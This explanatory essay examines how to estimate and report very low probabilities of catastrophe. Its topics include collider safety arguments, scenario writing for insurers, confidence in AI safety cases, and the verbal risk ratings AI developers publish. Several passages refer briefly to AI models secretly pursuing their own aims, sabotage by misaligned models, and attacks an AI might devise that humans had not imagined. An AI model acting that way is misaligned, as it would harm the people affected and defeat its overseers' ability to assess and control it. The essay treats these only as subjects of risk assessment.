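Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. One analysis used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

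That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. To keep the added risk below 2 in a billion, the chance of disaster if there were an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Five years after the collider started running, physicist Max Tegmark and philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed a universe in which the Earth had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues cite the case as proof that experts can miss an important flaw. The argument's conclusion still held, though, because the corrected limit was 2,000 times lower than the earlier one.

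For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means the probability of disaster could be at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

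*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main black-hole analysis, spoke at a conference of far lower probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may fairly summarize what the physics implies if it is right. But to accept such a figure as the overall probability, one would have to be practically certain that the physics is right, or that the Earth would be safe even if it is wrong.

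### What if the argument is wrong?

The weakest part of the calculation is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, yet the result depends heavily on it. The table fixes the stated risk at 1 in a million and the chance of a flaw at 1%.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total, in a million |
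|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 |

The left column should give the probability a person would assign after discarding the argument but keeping everything else they know. For some events, that probability is already very low. Critics told Ord and colleagues that, by their reasoning, nobody should drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one.

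Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

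Suppose the invented firm adds safeguards until its event tree gives a catastrophic share of one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the tree omits something important, such as a fault that disables every safeguard, and that the share would be 1% in that case. The overall share is then about 0.1%, and adding more safeguards of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

### Several independent arguments

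A second argument can reduce the risk that remains if the first one fails. The black-hole analysis used three arguments. The first was that black holes made in the collider would evaporate almost at once. If that were wrong, current physics suggested that they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that were wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

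Suppose two arguments each support a risk of 1 in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 when no sound argument remains, the total risk is about 1.1 in a million with both arguments, compared with about 11 in a million with only one.

Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw that ruins both arguments, such as a mistake in a theory they share. The total is then about 2.1 in a million, and further arguments with the same weakness could not bring it below 2 in a million. The catastrophe may also be more likely when both arguments fail than when only one does, because two failures suggest that the experts have misunderstood something basic. A new argument is therefore most useful if it relies on different theory and data and comes from different people.

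### Is there a lowest credible figure?

One could make this a rule, for example that nobody may claim a risk below 1 in a million. Such a rule would stop firms from making a product look safer by adding another safeguard to their calculations. It would also fit the error rates above, since someone who admits a 0.1% chance of a flaw and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if there is one cannot consistently claim a risk below 1 in a million.

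Ord and colleagues also allowed for the chance that their own method is wrong. Suppose a report states a risk of one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. A reader who is 90% sure the method is wrong should still put the risk at about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

A fixed limit would be wrong for many events, however. The chance that a given lottery ticket wins can be far below 1 in a million, and people calculate it correctly. Even if the draw were biased, a buyer would usually have no reason to think the bias favoured that ticket. A fixed limit also makes no sense without a unit of exposure. If the invented firm's agents carry out 20 million tasks a year, a minimum risk of 1 in a million per task would imply 20 catastrophes a year.

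Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities always count, anyone can block an activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Many experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are indeed far from tiny, but a single firm's chance of causing a $100 billion accident may well be tiny.

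The burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims a very low probability. They should state how likely their argument is to be wrong and why a catastrophe would be unlikely even then. The lowest credible figure is roughly the probability that the argument is wrong multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe if it is, so it differs from case to case.

### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

An argument can be free of mistakes and still omit the scenario that causes the disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on records consider only the first group. Carpenter and colleagues want to move as many events as possible from the third group to the second.

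The model for this approach is an exercise that US insurers carry out under a federal terrorism insurance programme. One scenario describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario also specifies the wind, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers.

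Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar routine for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the results, publishes them and writes another story.

If the writers and underwriters work separately, the writers can be imaginative and the underwriters sceptical. The underwriters may still overestimate an event's probability, because a vivid story can make the event seem more likely to anyone who reads it. The terrorism exercise is also mainly about estimating losses, so it is a weaker precedent for estimating probabilities.

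To add up the results, they use a compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size:

**total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N**

If loss events occur at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. Suppose underwriters judge that AI agents would corrupt a cloud provider's backups once in 1,000 years, at a cost of $50 billion. This scenario adds $50 million a year to the expected loss.

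Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does not write scenarios and notices each one only with probability π. The analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, which is $40 million a year in the example if π = 0.2. This comparison assumes the underwriters' figures are correct on average, so it shows the cost of ignoring a real risk but not whether underwriters can estimate one.

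The model also assumes that events arrive at a constant rate, that one event does not make the next more likely, that the size of a loss does not depend on how many events occur, and that the average loss is finite, which would be false for a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less. The agency can add up the scenarios' rates only if the scenarios do not overlap. But a story as specific as the one about Atlanta has a minute probability on its own, so the underwriters would have to judge the whole class of similar attacks, and someone would have to decide where each class ends.

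Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes may cluster, for instance after somebody discovers a new exploit, and that failures can spread from one sector to another. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret because a misaligned AI system might choose a kind of attack that humans had not imagined. They also warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. They do not report a trial of the routine they propose.

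The agency's total leaves out events that nobody has imagined, however many stories it commissions. The probability of those events is a second limit on how low the overall figure can go, and the model does not estimate it. One rough guide is Benjamin and colleagues' finding that the initial risk of some new rockets was three to ten times the known risk. Multiplying the invented panel's 0.1% by those ratios would give a catastrophic share of 0.3% to 1%. Multiplying makes less sense when the known risk is one in a billion, because fixing known dangers need not reduce the unimagined ones. The panel would do better to add a separate allowance, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their "other" category, unless it has already counted omitted scenarios as a possible flaw in its argument.

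### Confidence in AI safety cases

Some AI developers now write a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and the lowest ones, called leaf claims, rest directly on evidence. This structure lets assessors judge argument uncertainty one piece at a time.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Assessors first check the logic and look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. They then give each lowest-level claim a probability based on its evidence and combine these probabilities to get the confidence in the main claim.

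Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that if AI made a new type of attack possible, the developer would take the system offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave a 60% probability that monitoring would detect every such attack within a day, 90% that the developer would revise the safety case within five days, and 80% that it would then shut the system down within a day. They also needed probabilities for four supporting assumptions, such as that a test resembled real conditions. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave a confidence of 20%. A more cautious method adds up the probabilities that each component is false and subtracts the total from 1. That total was more than 1, so the confidence was zero.

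To be 95% confident in the whole argument, assessors would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of its seven components, and a full safety case has many more. Even 95% confidence would not support a very low probability. If a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance when the argument was wrong, the 5% chance of its being wrong would add 50 in a million to the probability of catastrophe. Reducing that to 1 in a million would take 99.9% confidence overall and about 99.986% in each component.

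Multiplication can also penalize thorough work, because each extra claim lowers the result even if it clarifies the reasoning. It treats the components as independent, although the same team and budget may support several of them. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result by hand, which brings back the subjectivity the calculation was supposed to control. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also describes adding a second line of argument to raise confidence in a claim. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating confidence mainly for less critical systems.

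Somebody has to supply the probabilities for the leaf claims. Barrett and colleagues tested a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing 40 kinds of expert. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts, though its probabilities were less extreme. Less extreme probabilities may help on ordinary questions, but a safety case needs a panel that can distinguish 99% from 99.99%, and 100 questions are too few to test that.

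Some assessors instead count defeaters, which are doubts about the safety argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score such as "7 out of 8", meaning that the developer has resolved seven of the eight doubts identified. The score does not show how serious the eighth doubt is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour, and recommends recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each doubt. The main claim in one AI safety case had a target of 1 in 10,000. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that nobody had derived this number or assessed confidence in it, and lists this as an unresolved defeater.

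Outside reviewers have run into more basic problems, such as undefined terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a three-month review by six people, each working about a day a week. They examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. It covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

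The reviewers also doubted a central premise, that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which involved no stealth, crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike case is enough to refute a claim that severe harm always requires stealth. Two of the reviewers also tried to calculate how strongly the evidence supported the developer's claims. The exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they did not find the resulting numbers directly useful.

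## Should the judgement be given as one number, a range or something else?

The invented panel may still be unsure of the catastrophic share. Suppose its members agree that the share is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. They could report an average, a range or a statement of how much they know, and their choice can change what the firm does.

### The case for one number

The Bayesian argument for a single probability is that people have to act, and their actions imply a probability even if they never state one. Suppose a safeguard would prevent every catastrophe and cost $500 million a year. With two accidents a year and losses of $100 billion per catastrophe, it breaks even if 0.25% of accidents are catastrophic, counting everybody's losses, not only the firm's. A firm that weighs costs against average losses is therefore acting as if the share is at least 0.25% if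 it buys the safeguard, and lower if it declines. A firm that never settles on a figure can easily contradict itself, for example by buying this safeguard for one department and turning down a cheaper, equally good one for another.

The panel's three possibilities have a median of 0.1%, but their mean is much higher:

**(1/100 + 1/1,000 + 1/10,000) ÷ 3 = 0.37%**

If the firm uses the mean, the safeguard prevents an average loss of $740 million a year, so the firm should buy it. Using the median lowers that figure to only $200 million, which is too little to justify the price.

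The mean is the right figure for the next accident. Three million accidents, a million at each of the three shares, would include 10,000, 1,000 and 100 catastrophes, or 11,100 in total, which is 0.37%. The firm doesn't know which share applies to its next accident, so the chance that the accident will be a catastrophe is 0.37%. The median instead gives the middle of the panel's opinions about the share.

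Anyone who will use the estimate over several years needs the three possibilities and their weights as well as the mean. If the share were certain to be 0.37%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 accidents would be about 98%. The panel thinks the share may be far lower, so its weights imply a chance of about 58%. The panel would also lower its estimate of the share to about 0.075% after 300 accidents without a catastrophe, whereas somebody certain of 0.37% would not change theirs.

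### Do means mislead?

Bates, a health economist, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when a risk depends on several uncertain steps. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of catastrophe, once advanced AI exists, at 15%. Bates divided the path to an out-of-control AI disempowering humanity into six steps and asked 42 people for the probability of each. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

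Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. Bates gives the geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate, though the essay puts more emphasis on the spread. One low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are.

The gap between 1.6% and 18.7% comes mostly from the choice of average. Multiplying independent draws does not lower the simple mean, which Bates puts at perhaps 15%. The invented panel's geometric mean is 0.1%, the same as its median. But a geometric mean of possible risks is not the probability of the event. If the panel gave equal weight to a share of 1 in 100 and a share of one in a million, the next accident would have a 0.5% chance of being catastrophic, while the geometric mean would be 0.01%.

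To support the argument, Bates borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God flips a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The example works because 5 billion is an average number of civilizations, whereas the chance that there are any aliens is 50%, which is itself the mean of 100% and 0%.

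The evidence for a low-risk world is also weaker than the main result implies. In two alternative analyses, one restricted to the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, the share of simulations with a risk below 3% fell to between 35% and 40%, so the risk was no longer more likely than not to be that low. Bates acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are correlated. It also takes each step's answer from a different person, which mixes a consistent pessimist's answers with other people's, as in the earlier example of two experts.

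Bates is right that a plan made for the average may suit none of the possibilities. If the firm buys the $500 million safeguard, it wastes money in two cases out of three. If it knew the true share first, it would buy the safeguard only at 1 in 100 and otherwise bear an expected loss of $200 million or $20 million a year. Its average cost would be $240 million a year instead of $500 million. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $260 million a year, a figure that can't be calculated from the mean alone.

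### Bands

Some assessors think that even 0.37% is too precise. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, "PRA for AI", in which assessors place each scenario in a band of probability and a band of severity. Most of the probability bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A table converts each pair of bands to a risk level from 0 to 9.

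The framework measures the chance of an outcome over a stated period. In the example of an invented firm over one year, a $100 billion accident falls in the "devastating" severity band, which starts at $40 billion.

| Catastrophic share | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Probability band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 7 |
| 0.37% (the mean) | 0.74% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 6 |
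| 0.1% (the median) | 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 |

The mean and the median fall in the same band, so two members who disagreed about which to report could both accept level 6 but would still disagree about the safeguard. The severity bands lose even more information, because "devastating" runs from $40 billion to $35 trillion. Two risks in the same cell of the table could have expected losses of $40 million and nearly $350 billion a year. The $40 billion lower limit may also be a mistake. The same band starts at 40,000 deaths, and the bands on either side of it equate a death with $10 million. At that rate, the limit would be $400 billion and the firm's accident would fall one band lower.

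Assessors judge a long scenario step by step, as in an event tree, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps also multiplies their uncertainty. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole scenario lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, which spans three tenfold bands.

When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. The report card then shows the highest risk level among the scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues choose the highest so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. However, ten separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 500 chance of producing a catastrophe, would together have nearly a 1 in 50 chance, and the card would still show level 6. The other nine would appear only in a separate table that counts the scenarios in each cell.

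The scale's lowest ordinary band ends at 1 in 100 million, and the only band below that is for chances smaller than 1 in a trillion. No band covers the chances in between, so an assessor who thinks a global catastrophe has a 1 in a billion chance must choose between risk level 6 and risk level 0.

Some of the examples meant to help assessors choose a band are also wrong. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, but the framework lists it as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. It also lists four of a kind in poker as rarer than a straight flush. These mistakes are easy to fix, but an assessor who trusted the dice example would misjudge a probability by a factor of more than 46.

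### Bounds

Wisakanto and colleagues compare their bands to probability bounds analysis, in which an assessor gives a lower and an upper limit for each input and calculates the widest range of results those limits allow. If the two experts' earlier figures of 5% and 20% are the limits for each step in the agent example, the catastrophic share is between 0.0125% and 0.8%. This range holds however the errors in the three judgements are related, because its ends come from setting all the steps to their lowest values or all to their highest.

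Bounds can also describe a whole distribution. Suppose the panel is at least 50% sure that the share is no more than 0.1%, at least 90% sure that it is no more than 1%, and certain that it is no more than 5%. The highest mean consistent with those statements is:

**50% × 0.1% + 40% × 1% + 10% × 5% = 0.95%**

The lowest mean is zero, because the panel has not ruled out a share of zero. Without the 5% limit, the highest mean would be about 10.5%, and nearly all of that would come from the 10% of confidence that the panel left unassigned. The estimate therefore depends on a part of the distribution the panel has hardly considered.

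A wide range can leave a decision open. With a share between 0.0125% and 0.8%, the $500 million safeguard would prevent average losses of $25 million to $1.6 billion a year. A cautious firm could plan for the upper limit and buy it, but by the same rule it would buy any safeguard costing less than $1.6 billion, even if the panel thought a share near 0.8% very unlikely. If the firm instead gives different weights to different parts of the range, it is back to calculating a mean. A range is most useful when all of it lies on one side of the break-even point. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year, the firm should buy it at any share in the range, so the panel would not need to argue further.

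Asking for a range doesn't prevent partition dependence, either. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009), Smithson and Segale asked people without special training for lower and upper probabilities and found that the categories offered influenced both. When the suggested categories conflicted with the correct ones, some people widened their ranges to cover both. The researchers took this to suggest that ranges may handle conflicting information better than single numbers do.

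That helps only if the range gets wide enough. Suppose a panel member believes the catastrophic share is between 0.05% and 0.2%, but is shown four severity levels and gives a weight of 0.3 to an equal split of 25% per level. If both limits are pulled towards 25% with that weight, the member will report a range from 7.5% to 7.6%. This range looks precise but lies entirely above the one the member believes.

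### Belief and Plausibility

A range still treats ignorance as probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends separating the evidence for a catastrophe from the evidence against it. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics.

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Only one side definitely has a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

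For a catastrophe, an expert can give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. The probability is:

**p = C ÷ (C + N)**

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give a probability of 25%. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and puts both Belief and Plausibility at 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way and puts Belief at 0.1% and Plausibility at 99.7%. A policymaker told only "25%" could not distinguish between the two experts' judgements.

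Lohn also shows how this might explain a disagreement in one study, where a group worried about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The two groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had much more evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked them about this, so it is only a possibility. But asking would be easy, and the answers would show whether to look for evidence of danger or of safety.

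For the agent example, a panel with detailed accident records might give [0.001, 0.999, 0], and one that had just started work might give [0.000001, 0.000999, 0.999]. Both imply a catastrophic share of 0.1%. The second panel's figure is fragile, because raising C from one in a million to two in a million would double it. Readers could also easily mistake that panel's Plausibility of 99.9% for a forecast that almost every accident will be catastrophic, so it needs careful explanation.

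The formula for p also assumes that whatever the expert doesn't know would turn out like the evidence already seen. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 49.9%, and would give about 42% for the die instead of 1/3. Lohn describes ignorance as in effect a uniform prior of 0.5, which fits these higher figures better than the formula in the brief.

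### Combining evidence that conflicts

The problem gets harder when an analyst combines experts' judgements. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe, and then how to treat the conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have studied the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works like a geometric mean.

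| How the analyst reads the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

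So the same two opinions can produce a Belief of 3% or 32%. Much of that difference arises because nobody asked the experts what they meant, and a second question would fix that. But the choice of rule can matter even when the experts have made their meaning clear.

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, and it applies to judgements of accident severity. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the next accident will be minor, another is 99% sure that it will be serious, and each gives the remaining 1% to a catastrophe. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the others and treats a catastrophe as certain, though both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives a catastrophe a Belief of 0.01% and treats the rest as ignorance.

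Defenders can reply that neither expert should completely rule out the outcome the other thinks most likely. If each expert moves one percentage point from that 99% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief in catastrophe of 1.5%. This is far more sensible, but the method's results need careful checking because a shift of one percentage point can change the answer from 1.5% to 100%.

Lohn concedes that these strange and varied results are an important shortcoming. The brief also cites Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who often criticized the theory but thought its language suited the way people describe evidence. Experts have had more practice with probabilities than with Beliefs, so their Beliefs may be less accurate. But people may find it easier to judge how reliable a witness is than whether the witness's claim is true. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication. Policymakers would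 still ask for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. Those two questions would be worth adding to the invented panel's form even if nobody combined the answers with a formula.

### Strength of knowledge

A simpler way to report ignorance is to label each probability with the strength of the knowledge behind it. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, has argued that risk should be defined by uncertainty instead of probability, as Lohn notes. In Aven's approach, assessors can still give probabilities, but they also rate the knowledge behind them by asking whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there are enough relevant data, whether specialists agree, and how well anyone understands the process.

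The three steps of the agent example all have a probability of 10%, but the knowledge behind them would probably get different ratings. The firm can test its monitoring software and staff hundreds of times, so its knowledge of how often nobody stops an agent promptly could be strong. Drills in restoring data give moderate support for the chance that nobody reverses the harm, though no drill is as large as a $100 billion accident. The knowledge behind the chance that harm spreads to other firms is weak, because it is based on a handful of cases and an untested idea of how firms are connected. Readers could see from the ratings which estimate to trust least.

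Wisakanto and colleagues similarly ask assessors to record, for each scenario, their assumptions, the quality and relevance of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. This is more work than choosing a label, but it gives critics something specific to check.

A Bayesian might measure the strength of a panel's knowledge by the weight of its prior, expressed as a number of imaginary accidents. Reporting that weight would be more informative than the words "weak" and "strong", which two panels may use differently. But the weight reflects only the uncertainty the panel has thought of. The panel can also say in words that its model of how harm spreads may be wrong altogether, which is hard to express as a number.

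The ratings are also judgements, usually made by the same people as the estimate. NASA's managers would presumably have rated their knowledge of the shuttle as strong, so someone outside the panel should check the ratings. It is also unclear how a rating should affect a decision. If an insurer adds a margin because the knowledge is weak, and the panel has already raised its mean for the same reason, the firm pays twice for the same uncertainty.

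The firm needs the panel's mean of 0.37% to decide on the safeguard, and it needs the three possibilities and their weights to update the judgement later. The ratings can help it decide what to investigate before it spends $500 million a year. In this example, it should first investigate how harm spreads between firms, because more drills would do little to narrow the range while that step remains a guess.

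## How should a judged estimate for AI deployment accidents be reported?

AI developers already publish judgements of catastrophic risk, but usually in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Sonnet 5, also rates the risk "very low" and notes that it is higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

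Anthropic kept the same label while saying that the risk had gone up, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds a difficulty because it argues from a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated very low. It reports that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. This comparison is reasonable for one model, but small increases can build up over a series of comparisons. If each of ten successive models were 20% riskier than the last, the final one would be about five times as risky as the first, though a developer could have described every step as no great change.

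In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that its separate claims imply a very low risk, which Anthropic rated "only low due to increased uncertainty". So a reader can't tell how much of the change came from Anthropic thinking a catastrophe more likely and how much from it being less sure of its estimate. The distinction matters because a higher probability calls for more safeguards, while greater uncertainty calls for more investigation.

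According to thezvi, Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. It factors this into the probability of misalignment, the harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is an amount, but Anthropic's headline ratings of "low" and "very low" come without numbers. The definitions that thezvi goes through cover "pervasive", "severe" and "known" misalignment, but not these ratings.

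### What readers make of such words

In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the warning, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. He told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, in which he argued for tying such words to numbers.

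Words for small probabilities cause more misunderstanding. In the European Union's vocabulary for the side effects of medicines, "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested this vocabulary in 2004 on patients taking statins. Those who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect put their chance of getting it at 18% on average, at least 180 times the probability the word is defined to mean. Patients who saw a percentage instead put it at about 2%, which was still too high but much closer.

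Harris and Corner found in 2011 that people read the same phrase, such as "unlikely", as a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability for a collapse of the banking system than for a corrupted spreadsheet. Budescu and colleagues showed people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a range of probabilities to each of its phrases. Readers generally chose numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they came nearer to the intended meaning when the range appeared next to the phrase.

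These experiments don't show how people interpret "very low alignment risk", and the phrase has no official probability range to compare their answers with. Anthropic could easily find out by asking its own staff, some regulators and some insurers to write down the yearly probability they associate with it. If the answers from the staff who chose the wording differed by a factor of 100, as experts' estimates for rare events often do, their agreement on the wording would have hidden a disagreement about the probability.

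### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which describes how a model could lead to harm, and Measure 3.4 covers estimating how probable and severe the harm is. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Measure 3.4 accepts estimates in several forms, including percentages paired with sums in euros and single qualitative scores, so a developer can meet the format requirement with a single word such as "moderate".

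California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk more exactly, in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and summaries of their assessments, but the law does not prescribe a method or require a probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, along with reports of critical safety incidents. Those reports could eventually give assessors counts of accidents and near misses, although they would still have to judge how many would have become catastrophes.

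SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That gives developers a reason to stay vague, since a prosecutor would struggle to show that "very low" was false. The prosecutor could much more easily challenge a stated 1 in 5,000 chance of a $1 billion accident in the next year, for instance with an internal email with an estimate of 1 in 50.

### Rules from climate science, food safety and intelligence

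Other fields have faced this problem for longer, and several have defined their probability words as numerical ranges. The table compares the scales from the IPCC, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US intelligence analysts.

| Phrase | IPCC | EFSA | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 55–80% |
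| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% | 5–20% |
| The lowest category | 0–1% | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Because the scales differ, a phrase conveys little unless the report names its scale. In its August report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the resulting harm. None of the three scales includes "somewhat likely", but if it means the same as "likely", multiplying the chance of such misalignment by the chance that safeguards fail gives up to 3.4% on the IPCC's scale, 0.5% to 3.4% on EFSA's, and 1% to 9% on the intelligence scale. The result would still have to be multiplied by the harm such a model would do. Anthropic may have had far smaller probabilities in mind, but readers can't tell from its wording.

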